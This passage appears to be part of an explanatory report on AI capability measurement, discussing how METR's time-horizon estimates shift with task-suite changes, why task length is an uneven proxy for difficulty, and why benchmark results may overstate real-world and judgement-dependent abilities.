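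Even without cheating, converting a time horizon into a claim about ability requires care. METR reported that when it changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed, so this is a question of content validity, meaning which tasks belong in the sample. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

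Benchmark results may also not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply. The company data are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give a model and may keep the easy ones for themselves or hand over only those they expect to succeed. But it is plausible that benchmarks overstate the length of task that models can handle, since they tend to use tasks that a program can mark.

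METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on automatically marked software tasks is therefore weak evidence of an equally long horizon on work that depends on judgement.
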